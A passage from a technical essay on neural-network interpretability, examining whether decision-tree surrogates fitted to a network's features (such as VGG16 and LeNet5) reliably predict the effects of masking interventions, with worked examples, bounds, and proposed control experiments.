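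Another possible explanation is that the masks did not work in the linear classifier either. In principle, an analyst could easily design a mask that does, by keeping only the features whose weight for class k is higher than their weight for any other class. Since no feature is negative, class k would then score at least as high as every other class, if the classifier adds no constants to its scores and at least some of these features are active. Hada and colleagues write only that they used the linear model's class-specific neurons, and they do not report what the masks did to the linear model. If the masks worked there, this is a clear case of a fairly accurate surrogate whose interventions did not transfer. Otherwise, the masks were poorly designed, and the result is not evidence about transfer.

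### Did better mimics give better masks?

None of these experiments varied fidelity on its own. The three surrogates differ in accuracy, in form, and in how the researchers derived masks from them. Any of these differences could explain why only the oblique tree's masks worked.

The researchers could have run a cleaner experiment by building the same masks from each of the oblique trees they had fitted to VGG16 and plotting the success rate against the tree's agreement with the network. If success fell steadily as agreement fell, the result would have supported their expectation that a good mimic gives similar results, and would have shown how good the mimic has to be.

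The comparison between training and test images comes closest to such an experiment. The VGG16 tree agrees with the network on 99.8% of the training images and on somewhere between 85.3% and 98.9% of the test images. The masks worked slightly better on the training images, as expected if transfer depends on fidelity. But both the network and the tree were fitted to those images, and networks are usually more confident about images they have trained on, which could make the masks work better regardless of the tree.

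### Interpreting the mimic instead of the network

Hada and colleagues raise the objection that an analyst who studies the mimic tree might wrongly assume that the network works the same way. If the tree relies heavily on feature i to recognise a class, they consider it risky to conclude that the network does too, especially when the mimic is inaccurate. They reply that they applied what they learned from the tree to the network and confirmed that it still held for most training and test images.

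For the masks, this is a good reply. But it works because they tested the masks on the network, so it would work equally well if the tree had been a poor mimic that happened to suggest good masks. They reason in the same way about the possibility that one network could yield very different trees. Because they evaluated the chosen masks on the network itself, they can say that those masks work. An engineer who skips this test because the tree has high fidelity cannot give the same reply.

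The reply also doesn't cover everything Hada and colleagues learned from the trees. The λ = 33 tree for VGG16 seems to group classes by their surroundings. Fire engines and sports cars are in one branch, while killer whales, speedboats and bald eagles, which appear against the sea or sky, are in another. Hada and colleagues infer that the network might misclassify a bald eagle standing on a road. This prediction is plausible and useful, but they did not test it with such pictures, so it is still a guess about the network based on the tree.

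### Extensions and replications

The one direct extension comes from the same research group. In 2025, Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán built six masks for a version of LeNet5 trained on the Fashion MNIST clothing images. Each mask came from a decision node in the tree and was meant to restrict the network to the classes below that node. They report that the masks redirected the network's predictions and conclude that a small fraction of its features drives its decisions.

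They show six confusion matrices in colour but, like the original, give no success rates. The trees are also less accurate than the earlier ones. Four of the six masks come from a tree with a test error of 13.0%, while the network's error is roughly 10.7%, so the two could disagree on anything from about 2% to 24% of the test images. If the masks worked as well as the authors suggest, a very accurate tree may not be necessary, but that is hard to know without success rates. In October 2025, Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán listed using such trees to probe language models as future work.

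There appears to be no independent replication of the masks as of December 2026. The closest study is *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025), a replication study of a related method. That method also fits a decision tree to a network's activations, but the tree predicts whether some property is present in the image, and the analyst reads rules from its paths. Hada and colleagues changed the activations, but the analyst using this method does not, so the study cannot confirm or refute their findings.

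## Why agreement on ordinary data does not guarantee agreement after an intervention

The tree and the head each assign a class to every possible list of features. They can therefore agree on every list that real images produce and still disagree on the lists that a mask produces.

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán ask only that the tree and head agree on data, calling exact equality "overkill in practice" because real data occupy a tiny, low-dimensional region of the space. This is a good reason if the tree only has to classify ordinary images, but a poor one if it also has to guide a mask, because the smaller the region is, the more easily a mask can produce a point outside it.

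*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple proof that copying one feature's value from one case to another can produce a case outside the region where the class's data lie. Suppose that a class has two features and that all its cases lie within a disc of radius r. One case lies on the right edge, at (r, 0) from the centre, and another at the top, at (0, r). If an analyst copies the first coordinate of the right-hand case into the top one, the result is (r, r). This point is about 1.41r from the centre, so it lies outside the disc, although each of its coordinates is normal for the class. The paper extends the proof to almost every shape the data could have, the exception being a box with sides parallel to the axes.

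A mask that sets features to zero can also produce combinations of feature values that don't occur in the data. Zero is a common value for a single ReLU feature, but an image of a lion may never produce zeros in all the masked features while the others keep their usual values for a lion.

### A feature with a duplicate

The smallest example needs only two features, z₁ and z₂, which are always equal on ordinary data. Both are 1 in positive cases and 0 in negative ones. The tree tests z₁ alone and predicts "positive" if z₁ ≥ 1. The network's head could be either of these:

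- a redundant head, which predicts "positive" if z₁ + z₂ ≥ 1
- a single-feature head, which predicts "positive" if z₁ ≥ 1

| Features (z₁, z₂) | Where they come from | Tree | Redundant head | Single-feature head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | ordinary negative case | negative | negative | negative |
| (1, 1) | ordinary positive case | positive | positive | positive |
| (0, 1) | positive case with z₁ set to zero | negative | **positive** | negative |
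| (1, 0) | positive case with z₂ set to zero | positive | positive | positive |

The tree always agrees with both heads on ordinary data, and collecting more of it would not change that. To remove the positive class, an analyst reads the tree and sets z₁ to zero. This works on every positive case with the single-feature head but fails on every one with the redundant head, because z₂ is still 1.

The last row of the table is like the control experiment in which Hada and colleagues switched off the features that their VGG16 tree does not use. Switching off z₂ changes neither head, so both pass this test. This is evidence that the tree's features are sufficient for the network's decision, but a mask can remove a class only if those features are also necessary.

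Redundancy interferes less with forcing a class on every case than with removing a class. If the analyst sets z₁ to 1 in a negative case, the features become (1, 0), and both heads predict "positive". This asymmetry matches the results on VGG16 and LeNet5, where None to class k was less reliable than All to class k. However, the large constants in the All to class k masks may explain part of the difference.

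A sparsity penalty can make the problem worse. Suppose z₂ is a slightly weaker duplicate of z₁, with a value of 0.9 whenever z₁ is 1. To add 1 to a node's weighted sum, the tree needs a weight of 1 on z₁ or about 1.11 on z₂. The penalty grows with the size of the weights, so it is smallest when all the weight is on z₁. The resulting tree is easier to read, but it omits z₂, which the analyst would also have to switch off.

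### Overdetermination and self-repair

The redundant head is a case of overdetermination, in which several internal pathways are each sufficient for the same output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on why explanations of networks are often unreliable, gives almost the same example. An input X is 0 or 1, two internal units A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. The candidate explanations are circuits instead of trees, where a circuit is a subset of the units and the other units are fixed at zero.

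On ordinary inputs, the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the output perfectly, and only the empty circuit fails. No general preference for simplicity can choose between {A} and {B}, because they are equally small and swapping the two units leaves the network unchanged. Both are also incomplete. If a researcher forces A to 1, the network outputs 1 whatever the input. The circuit {B} omits A, so it wrongly predicts 0 when X is 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way, leaving only {A, B}.

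The tree that tests z₁ alone makes the same mistake as the circuit {A}. Two simple interventions are enough to find the mistake here, because the network has only two pathways and the researcher knows where they are. In a large network, pathways may be redundant only in some contexts, and the paper treats finding the interventions that separate them as an open problem.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports a related result in language models. When researchers disabled an attention layer, which moves information between words, another attention layer had a larger effect and partly compensated. This is surprising because nobody disables layers in normal use, so it isn't obvious why training would prepare the model for it.

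*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this compensation, which researchers call self-repair. Suppose that one component directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word, but the score falls by only 0.2 when researchers disable it. The other 0.3 is self-repair. Someone who had measured the component's contribution only on ordinary text would have predicted a drop of 0.5.

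*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) disputes that the model repairs anything. It argues that some components already counteract the disabled one in the intact model, and that how strongly they do so depends on how active it is. Disabling the component therefore also removes some of the counteraction, which looks like a repair. The disagreement matters for predicting interventions because a researcher could in principle detect existing counteraction before disabling anything. But a surrogate tree fitted only to the model's final answers would still miss it. On either account, the intervention has a smaller effect than the component's ordinary contribution suggests.

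### How much disagreement a mask can cause

Fidelity limits how often the tree and head disagree after the mask if the mask produces features that also occur in ordinary data. Let p(z) be the probability of the features z on ordinary data and q(z) their probability after the mask. Let D be the set of features on which the tree and head disagree. The masked tree and the masked head receive the same features, so their disagreement rate after the mask is the probability of D under q.

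Now suppose that no features are more than W times as probable after the mask as before it, so q(z) ≤ W p(z) for every z. Then

disagreement after the mask = Σ q(z) ≤ Σ W p(z) = W × ordinary disagreement

where both sums run over the features in D. W is at least 1, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. It equals 1 only if the mask leaves the distribution of features unchanged.

For VGG16, the tree disagrees with the network on 0.2% of the training images and on between 1.11% and 14.69% of the test images. The bound then gives these limits on disagreement after a mask:

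| Ordinary disagreement | W = 5 | W = 20 | W = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1% | 4% | 20% |
| 1.11% | 5.6% | 22.2% | no useful limit |
| 14.69% | 73.5% | no useful limit | no useful limit |

The first row is too optimistic for new images because the tree was fitted to the training images. For the test images, W would have to be about 9 or less to keep disagreement under 10%, even if ordinary disagreement is as low as possible.

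The bound can be exact. Suppose the two duplicate features almost always match, so that (0, 0) and (1, 1) each make up 49.5% of ordinary cases and (0, 1) and (1, 0) each make up 0.5%. The tree disagrees with the redundant head only on (0, 1), so observational fidelity is 99.5%. Setting z₁ to zero leaves half of all cases at (0, 1), which is 100 times its ordinary share. W is therefore 100, and the bound on disagreement is 100 × 0.5% = 50%, which is also the actual disagreement.

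If the mismatched cases disappear from ordinary data, fidelity rises to 100%, but the disagreement after the mask is still 50%. The features (0, 1) now have zero probability in ordinary data, so no finite W exists and there is no bound. Fidelity is perfect only because the data lack the rare cases that would have revealed the second pathway.

A mask may also take only some cases outside the data. If a share s of the masked cases has features that never occur ordinarily, and W limits the rest, disagreement is at most

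s + W × ordinary disagreement

With s = 2%, W = 5 and an ordinary disagreement of 1%, the limit is 7%.

The bound is difficult to use on a real network because it is hard to estimate the probability of a list of 8,192 numbers, and Hada and colleagues don't attempt it. Their masks for All to class k probably have no finite W, because the added constants seem to push the features far above their usual values. Those masks still worked on nearly every image. This is consistent with the bound, because the tree and the network may agree even without a finite W, but the tree's fidelity on ordinary images can't then be the reason.

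An analyst can make W finite by including masked features in the test data and recording how the head classifies them. If a tenth of the test cases are masked, any given masked features are at most ten times as probable under the mask as in the test data, so W is at most 10. But the analyst can then measure the disagreement on masked features directly instead of inferring it.

### What no amount of ordinary data can settle

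In the example with two identical features, a cleverer method of fitting the tree would not help. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, prove a general version of this, which they call the observational floor. They consider a set V of causal models that all fit the same ordinary data. R(P, P′) is the share of the permitted interventions to which models P and P′ respond differently. A learner sees only ordinary data and returns a model P̂. Then, for at least one model P* in V that could be the true one,

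expected R(P̂, P*) ≥ ½ × the largest R(P, P′) in V

The proof is short:

1. Choose two models, P and P′, that both fit the data and respond differently to a share δ of the interventions.
2. The learner sees the same data whichever of them is true, so it returns the same P̂ in both situations. If it makes random choices, its answers have the same probabilities in both.
3. Wherever P and P′ respond differently, P̂ can match only one of them. Its error rates against P and P′ therefore add up to at least δ.
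4. At least one of these error rates is δ/2 or more.

The argument holds for any number of training cases. More data can remove models from V only by including situations on which those models differ. If ordinary data never include such situations, adding more of them does not change the floor.

Setting z₁ to zero in a positive case always makes the redundant and single-feature heads respond differently. δ is therefore 1 and the floor is 50%, so any rule based on ordinary data will be wrong at least half the time for at least one of the heads. The tree always predicts "negative", which is wrong every time for the redundant head and never for the single-feature head. A coin toss would be wrong half the time for both.

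The theorem limits only what an analyst can infer from ordinary data. Someone with access to the network can set z₁ to zero, run the head and see which candidate it is. Khanzadeh and colleagues build on this with a procedure that keeps choosing interventions until the remaining models agree.

They also demonstrate the problem with images of three handwritten digits in coloured ink. The first digit is a pointer that selects the left of the other two digits if it is small (0 to 4) and the right one if it is large (5 to 9). The correct label is 1 if the selected digit is large. In the ordinary images, large digits are always close to red and small ones close to green. A network can therefore label every ordinary image correctly from the shapes of the digits or from their colours alone.

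The researchers trained ordinary convolutional networks on up to 60,000 of these images, and the networks made no errors on held-out images. The researchers then edited one digit at a time, either recolouring it or swapping it for a digit of the other size. The networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels on 26% of the edits. Colour-based labels differ from shape-based labels on 26.6% of the same edits, so the networks had apparently learned to use colour.

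This experiment doesn't involve a surrogate tree, but a tree that applied the shape rule would match these networks on every held-out image and disagree with them on about 26% of the edits.

More training data of the same kind made no difference, since the disagreement was already 26.4% with 300 images. A few digits in random colours helped much more. With 60,000 training images, the results were:

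| Digits with a random colour | Error on held-out images | Disagreement with shape labels on edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 26.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 13.3% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.4% | 3.2% |

The networks that score best on held-out data are the worst at following the shape rule after an edit. Colouring the digits at random helps because the ordinary data then includes digits whose colour doesn't match their shape.

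In a simpler version with only pure red and pure green ink, the researchers could count the possibilities. Each digit has four combinations of size and colour, and two of them, small red and large green, never occur. The network's internal reading of a digit could therefore depend on its shape, its colour, both together or either one. With four possibilities for each of three digits, 64 models fit the data equally well. The theorem implies that whichever model an observer picks, that model will mispredict at least 36% of the interventions that change up to two things, for some network consistent with the data.

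They also built networks with an internal unit that correctly indicated the pointer's size in 99.0% of the mismatched cases but had no effect on the output. The rest of the network read the pointer through separate units, so flipping this one changed nothing. A surrogate tree could easily use such a unit because it predicts the pointer's size so well, and the mask would then have no effect on the network.

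### When agreement does carry over

The bound on W describes one case in which agreement carries over, when the mask produces features that are reasonably common in ordinary data. Measuring the distance from the masked features to the nearest ordinary ones is not a reliable check for this, because features can be close to ordinary ones and still be rare.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. They added hidden pathways that stayed inactive on every prompt in their benchmark, so the edited models gave the same answers as the originals. They then ran 1,405,500 interventions with the pathways switched on and off. In many successful interventions, the model gave the intended answer only because a hidden pathway became active. Models that agreed on every benchmark prompt therefore responded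 differently to the same intervention.

Liu and Chen then checked whether distance from the ordinary features could identify the successes that depended on a hidden pathway. They scored each distance measure by how often it ranked a randomly chosen hidden-pathway success as further from the ordinary features than a randomly chosen genuine one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the hidden-pathway successes tended to be closer to the ordinary features than the genuine ones. Neither measure scored above 0.62 on any task.

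Liu and Chen designed these artificial pathways to switch on just beyond the range of the benchmark prompts. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on individual units outside their usual range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% of successes on one grammar task relied on such units when the researchers used one type of intervention that they had trained on the model. The danger therefore varies a lot between models and interventions. Masks designed on a tree may be less exposed to it, because nobody has searched the network for changes that happen to work.

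A mask can also move the features a large distance without changing the network's answer. Grant and colleagues point out that a layer with weights W_h computes the same result from h and h + v whenever W_h v = 0. The first layer of VGG16's head has 4,096 units and receives 8,192 features, so changes along at least 4,096 independent directions in feature space have no effect on its output.

Agreement on ordinary data does not guarantee agreement after an intervention, because the tree might respond to a change that the head ignores. Suppose the head reads only z₂, while the tree tests z₁. Setting z₁ to zero then leaves the network's output unchanged but can change the tree's answer. For agreement to carry over, both the tree and the head have to ignore the change.

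#### Wide margins

If the head favors one class by a wide margin, its choice can stay the same even when the features move some distance from an ordinary case. Suppose that at an ordinary case with features z′, the head scores its chosen class at least γ higher than any other class, and that this lead shrinks by at most L for each unit of distance the features move. The head must then choose the same class at every point closer to z′ than γ/L. With a lead of 6 and L = 2, that radius is 3.

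If the masked features m(z) lie within this radius, and the tree gives m(z) and z′ the same class, then

g(m(z)) = g(z′) = T(z′) = T(m(z))

The first step follows from the margin, the second from the tree's agreement with the network on an ordinary case, and the third from the tree itself. The masked network therefore does what the masked tree does.

The margin has to be wide at an ordinary example of the class the mask is meant to produce. A wide margin at the original image helps only if the mask should leave that image's class unchanged. If the mask is supposed to turn a lion into a tiger cat, a large lead for "lion" makes that change harder.

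In the redundant head example, the score for "positive" is z₁ + z₂ − 1. The mask changes the features to (0, 1), which is at a distance of 1 from both ordinary points. The score has an absolute value of 1 at each of those points and can change by up to √2 ≈ 1.41 per unit of distance, so the safe radius is about 0.71. The masked features are outside that radius, so the test correctly gives no guarantee.

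The bound based on L will often give no guarantee on large networks either, even for masks that work. The usual way to find a safe value of L is to multiply together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change, and the product is often far larger than the stretching that actually occurs. The masks also move the features a long way. For example, adding 1 to each of 100 features moves them a Euclidean distance of 10.

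### Making the tree and the network equal

The safest solution is to make the tree and the head give the same class for every possible list of features. Any intervention that works in the tree then also works in the network, regardless of W and the margin. The main difficulty is doing this while keeping the network accurate and the tree readable.

#### Replacing the head with the tree

The simplest way to guarantee agreement after an intervention is to discard the network's head. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán keep the network's early layers, F, and use the tree, T, as the classifier, so the new model computes T(F(x)). They note that what they learn from the tree is guaranteed to be correct for this hybrid, whereas for the original network they can only check it by experiment. A mask that sends every case to class k in the tree does the same in the hybrid, with exactly the same side effects,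 because the tree now makes the decision.

The hybrid is less accurate than the network. On the Fashion MNIST clothing images, the best hybrid has a test error of 11.7%, about one percentage point higher than the network's. Using the earlier trees in the same way would reduce the accuracy of VGG16 and LeNet5 by a similar amount. But the hybrid runs faster, and its classifier is much smaller. The clothing tree has 1,298 nonzero parameters, while the layers it replaces have 59,134.

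Another drawback is that Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán have no way to train the whole hybrid together. The tree gives the early layers no useful gradient, so training can't adjust them to reduce the tree's errors. These layers keep the features they learned for the old head.

An engineer who can choose which model to deploy may reasonably accept a loss of about one percentage point in exchange for a guarantee. But the hybrid doesn't help someone who has to audit the original network, because it is a different model and its guarantee doesn't cover how the original head responds to a mask.

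#### Converting the network exactly

We can also rewrite the network itself as a tree. Once we know which ReLU units are active, meaning that their weighted sums are positive, the rest of the calculation is linear. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) uses this to build a tree that gives the same output as a ReLU network for every input. The tree tests whether a unit's sum is positive, branches on the result, and repeats this with other units until it can determine the output.

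Such a tree can be very large, because n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units. The head of VGG16 has 8,192 units in its two hidden layers, which allows up to about 10²⁴⁶⁶ combinations. Many of them may be impossible, but even a tiny fraction would be far too many to store. The tests would also be hard to read, because each one can involve thousands of features with nonzero weights.

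*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) builds only the branches of the tree that the data use. On those branches, the tree still exactly equals the network. But a mask may activate a combination of units that never occurred in the data, and the tree has no branch for it. This is better than a wrong prediction, since the analyst can see that the branch is missing. The analyst could add it by running the head on the masked features to see which units are active, but that run would already give the network's answer.

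An exact tree can be small if the network is designed with the right structure. *Programming by Rewards* (2020) describes a restricted type of three-layer network that can always be rewritten as a decision tree, and vice versa. Each unit in the first layer performs one of the tree's tests, so a complete tree with six levels of tests needs 2⁶ − 1 = 63 first-layer units. An ordinary head like VGG16's does not satisfy these restrictions, so the equivalence is useful for designing a new model but not for analysing an existing one.

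#### Training a network to resemble a tree

A less drastic approach is to keep an ordinary network but train it so that a small tree can imitate it. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, add a penalty to the network's training objective:

minimise prediction error + λ × average path length

The average path length is the average number of tests a case passes through in a decision tree fitted to the network's current predictions. The penalty is larger for a network whose predictions need a long, complicated tree.

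One drawback is that a large λ makes the network too simple for its task, which reduces its accuracy. Wu and colleagues lessen this problem by dividing the inputs into regions that experts already recognise, such as patients who have had surgery and those who have not, and fitting a separate tree in each region. They penalise mainly the regions with the longest paths, so that the network can't compensate for a complicated region by oversimplifying another.

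Training is also difficult. The path length has no useful gradient, so they trained a second, small network to estimate it from the main network's weights. They found that these estimates were very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and that repeated runs often produced different networks. One version, which penalised only the most complex region, took about 900 passes through the data to train, nine times as many as with other penalties. They fixed this by penalising a few regions at once, and they made the estimates more reliable by using extra training examples and a tree-fitting procedure without random choices.

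Even successful training doesn't make the network equal to the tree. Wu and colleagues fit the tree to the network's predictions on ordinary inputs, so the penalty does not depend on what the network would do with altered features. In the example with duplicate features, a network with the redundant head and one with the single-feature head make identical predictions on ordinary data. They therefore get the same tree and the same penalty, so the training does not favor the network in which the mask works.

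## What a successful intervention says about the tree

After their masks worked, Hada and colleagues concluded that the neurons involved "play a well-defined role in the classification". They compare the result with experiments in which stimulating about 20 neurons in the visual cortex of mice triggered behaviour that normally follows a visual stimulus. Their reasoning is the converse of the inference from tree to network, because it uses a mask's success as evidence that the tree describes how the network classifies images.

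A mask that works is strong evidence for the tree only if the mask would probably have failed with a wrong tree. Suppose a mask has a 95% chance of working if the tree describes the network correctly and an 80% chance if it doesn't. Someone who was 50% confident in the tree should be about 54% confident after seeing the mask work (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80)).

### Why a wrong tree can give a working mask

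Take a head with three features, a, b and c, that chooses class A, B or C according to which feature is largest. In ordinary cases, one feature is 1 and the others are 0. Two different trees agree with this head on every ordinary case:

- The A-first tree chooses A if a − b − c ≥ 0. Otherwise, it chooses B if b − c ≥ 0 and C if not.
- The C-first tree chooses C if c − a − b ≥ 0. Otherwise, it chooses B if b − a ≥ 0 and A if not.

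| Features (a, b, c) | A-first tree | C-first tree | Head |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), ordinary | A | A | A |
| (0, 1, 0), ordinary | B | B | B |
| (0, 0, 1), ordinary | C | C | C |
| (0, 0.1, 0), an A case masked towards B | B | B | B |
| (1, 0.7, 0.6), several features active | **B** | A | A |
| (0.6, 0.7, 1), several features active | C | **B** | C |

Both trees give the same mask for sending every case to B, which switches off a and c, keeps b, and adds a small constant to b. The mask works perfectly on the head. But the head compares all three features at once, so it separates neither A nor C first. An analyst who concluded from the mask's success that the network first checks for class A would be wrong.

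The mask works because this head is additive, meaning each feature raises or lowers each class's score by an amount that doesn't depend on the other features. If a head is even roughly additive, switching off the features that favour rival classes pushes almost any case towards the target class. For the mask to work, the tree only has to identify which features favour which class, so the order of its tests doesn't matter.

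Identifying those features is still an achievement. If each of VGG16's masks had sent the images to one of the 16 classes at random, the chance of all 16 masks hitting the intended class would have been about 1 in 18 billion billion. But researchers can also estimate which features favour which class with a linear classifier, or with a simple list of each feature's average value in each class.

The linear classifier's masks failed on VGG16. If they worked in the linear classifier itself, this failure is some evidence for the tree, because it suggests that not every sensible estimate is enough.

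### Control and mechanism

Hada and colleagues reply that their masks work in the network, whatever other trees it might yield. That is enough for an engineer who only needs a working mask, but it does not support the tree as an account of the mechanism. If a very different tree would also have produced a working mask, the mask's success is not evidence for one tree over the other. Five random starting trees gave similar results, but this reduces the worry only a little, because all five runs used the same sparsity penalty. That penalty could have favoured the same features each time even if the network relied equally on others.

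In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) adopt the view that to explain an outcome is to identify what makes a difference to it, answer questions about what would have happened otherwise, and make some control possible. On this view, control and explanation are not so separate, and a working mask contributes to an explanation. But the mask provides an answer to only one "what if" question, while a tree implies answers to many others, including those in the last two rows of the table.

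*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this idea precise by treating every explanation as a surrogate for a declared set of questions. Its authors ask researchers to specify three things: a distribution μ of questions about the network, a set of permitted explanations, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over questions q from μ of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

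If several explanations tie for the lowest error, we cannot use the questions to pick a single best one. In the example, both trees have zero error on ordinary cases and on the mask for B. Adding questions can only shrink the set of explanations that answer everything correctly. The question about (1, 0.7, 0.6) rules out the A-first tree, and the one about (0.6, 0.7, 1) rules out the C-first tree.

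The paper also warns against measuring one quantity and making a claim about another. A mask's success rate measures control over the output, so using it alone to support a claim about the order of the network's decisions would be this kind of mistake.

### Testing the method on a random network

The paper's title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because they did not correct for the number of tests. The equivalent check for a neural network is to replace its trained weights with random ones and run the same analysis. If the analysis still finds an explanation, finding one in the trained network is weak evidence that training put it there.

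This becomes a statistical test if the researcher repeats the analysis on B randomised networks:

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

In one experiment, the researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a network's activations. The probes predicted whether a film review was positive or negative from each layer of BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A random network can still pass on information about the words in a review, which may be enough for a probe to classify it.

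Some probes pass the test. Probes for the location of named places did clearly better on the final layers of a trained model than on versions with random weights in those layers.

### When the method has too much freedom

Probes only read activations, so it would be natural to hope that interventions avoid this problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed that interventions can fail in the same way. They studied causal abstraction, in which an algorithm counts as a description of a network if matching interventions on the two have matching effects. A test of an algorithm works like this:

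1. The researcher proposes an algorithm with an intermediate variable, such as whether two shapes are the same.
2. A trained function, called an alignment map, translates the network's activations into new coordinates, and some of these represent the variable.
3. The researcher runs the network on one input but replaces those coordinates with their values from a second input.
4. The researcher translates the result back into activations and lets the network finish.

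The score is the share of these swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's output.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm for a task the network performs. The main conditions are that each layer's activations identify the input exactly and that every output can be produced by setting the activations of any layer. A sufficiently flexible map can therefore send each swap to activations that produce the output the algorithm requires.

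Such maps also exist in practice. One task was to read a sentence about two people and name the one who receives something. Flexible maps scored 100% on language models with random weights, which cannot do this task. These models had no algorithm for the task, so the successful interventions reflected what the maps had learned.

This result has important limits. The score was low when the test sentences used names that were absent from the map's training data. Linear maps, which are much less flexible, followed the model's real ability more closely and came close to a perfect score only when the model was fully trained.

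Geiger and colleagues connect this debate to an older one in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that on a naive definition of implementation, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues respond that any claim about implementation is relative to a class of permitted translations, and that the best way to study which translations to permit is through generalisation and prediction. This seems right, and it explains the problem with the flexible maps, which stop working when the names change.

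By this standard, the success of Hada and colleagues' masks is better evidence than a successful swap through a flexible map. The masks act directly on the network's neurons, without a trained map, and nobody adjusted the tree to make them succeed. They also worked on test images.

Still, even with a simple map, an intervention can succeed on a rule the model doesn't follow. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained an alignment map that was only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They tested it on a deliberately absurd rule, that sentences about men take singular verbs and sentences about women take plural ones. The language model doesn't follow this rule, but the interventions strongly shifted its verbs toward the forms the rule requires. The map had linked a direction in the activations that separates men from women to a direction that controls the verb, although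 the model doesn't connect the two.

The researchers found a more worrying case when they studied arithmetic. A model adding two-digit numbers plausibly stores whether to carry a one, and they found two dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B that seemed to control the carry. Intervening on these dimensions could change the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. But when the researchers removed both dimensions, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. Removing random pairs left accuracy at about 99.1%, so the chosen pair may have contributed a little. The researchers note that a model can compensate for a missing part. Even so, the two dimensions were enough to control the answer but weren't necessary to compute it.

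Researchers disagree about how to interpret such cases. Sutter and colleagues describe an earlier exchange in which Makelov and colleagues called an intervention misleading if it relied on a direction that has no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine internal representation can lie partly along such a direction. This dispute affects masks that switch off individual neurons less, because they don't search for directions. But the distinction between sufficient and necessary features applies to masks too. Only the less reliable goal, None to class k, tests whether the tree's features are necessary.

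### Controls that would separate the explanations

Five controls would help to show why the tree's masks work:

| Control | If it works as well as the original | If it works clearly worse |
|---|---|---|
| Random masks of equal size | The choice of features hardly matters | The tree finds features that matter for the class |
| Masks from a linear classifier | Knowing which features favour which class is enough | The tree may capture how features combine |
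| Masks from a different tree with equal fidelity | Success cannot single out one tree | The first tree's features have a special role |
| Masks from deliberately poorer trees | Close imitation is unnecessary | Better mimics do give better masks |
| The same procedure on a network with a random head | Success is not evidence of what training taught the head | Success may depend on structure that training produced |

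Hada and colleagues tried a version of the linear control, but they report none of the others in the form described here.

**Random masks** should switch off as many features as the original masks and add the same constants to as many others. Otherwise, a difference between their results could be due to the size of the change. If a mask's effect depends on 200 of VGG16's 8,192 features, a random set of 200 would include only about five of them. The researcher should count how often the random mask produces the intended class, because large constants could easily make the network assign every image to some single class.

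**Linear masks.** The researcher should first confirm that each mask works in the linear classifier, and leave out any that fail there.

Refitting the tree from new random starting weights may lead back to the same features, so a stronger control would fit a second tree using only the 6,826 features that the first one ignores. If the second tree were equally faithful and its masks worked, the head would have at least two separate sets of features that can control its output. If no faithful tree could be fitted to the remaining features, that would support the first tree's choice.

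Raising the sparsity penalty makes a tree less faithful, but it also changes how many features the masks affect. Scrambling 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels in the trees' training data would reduce fidelity more directly, though the researcher should still check that the masks remain similar in size.

A random head's outputs are unrelated to the true labels, so the tree would have to learn from those outputs rather than the labels. The head might also put nearly every image in one class. Subtracting each class's average score would reduce this imbalance.

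The masks might fail on random heads simply because the tree imitated those heads poorly. If the masks worked, that would weaken the claim that they reveal what VGG16 learned, but it would be useful to engineers, because the method would then work even on heads with no learned structure.

None of these controls directly tests the order of the tree's decisions. To test the order, a researcher needs interventions like those in the last two rows of the three-feature example, which leave evidence for several classes active and make different trees predict different outputs.

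## How to measure agreement under intervention

All of these controls compare how well different masks work, but "work" can mean several things. A mask can have the effect the analyst wanted without the tree correctly predicting the network's response, and the reverse is also possible.

### Fidelity, success and side effects

Interventional fidelity is the probability that the tree and the head give the same class after the same mask:

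interventional fidelity = P[T(m(z)) = g(m(z))], where z = F(x)

The case x comes from a stated set of inputs, such as the test images, and the mask m from a stated intervention distribution, Π. Π could be uniform over VGG16's 16 All to class k masks, or put all its probability on one mask. If that one mask changes nothing, interventional fidelity equals observational fidelity.

The success rate and the side-effect rate do not involve the tree. They compare the masked network with the analyst's goal. If the goal is None to class "lion", the success rate is the share of images classified as "lion" before the mask that the network now puts in another class. The side-effect rate is the share of all other images whose class changes. Here are five invented cases:

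| Network before the mask | Masked tree | Masked network | Result | Tree and network agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lion | tiger cat | tiger cat | success | yes |
| lion | tiger cat | white wolf | success | no |
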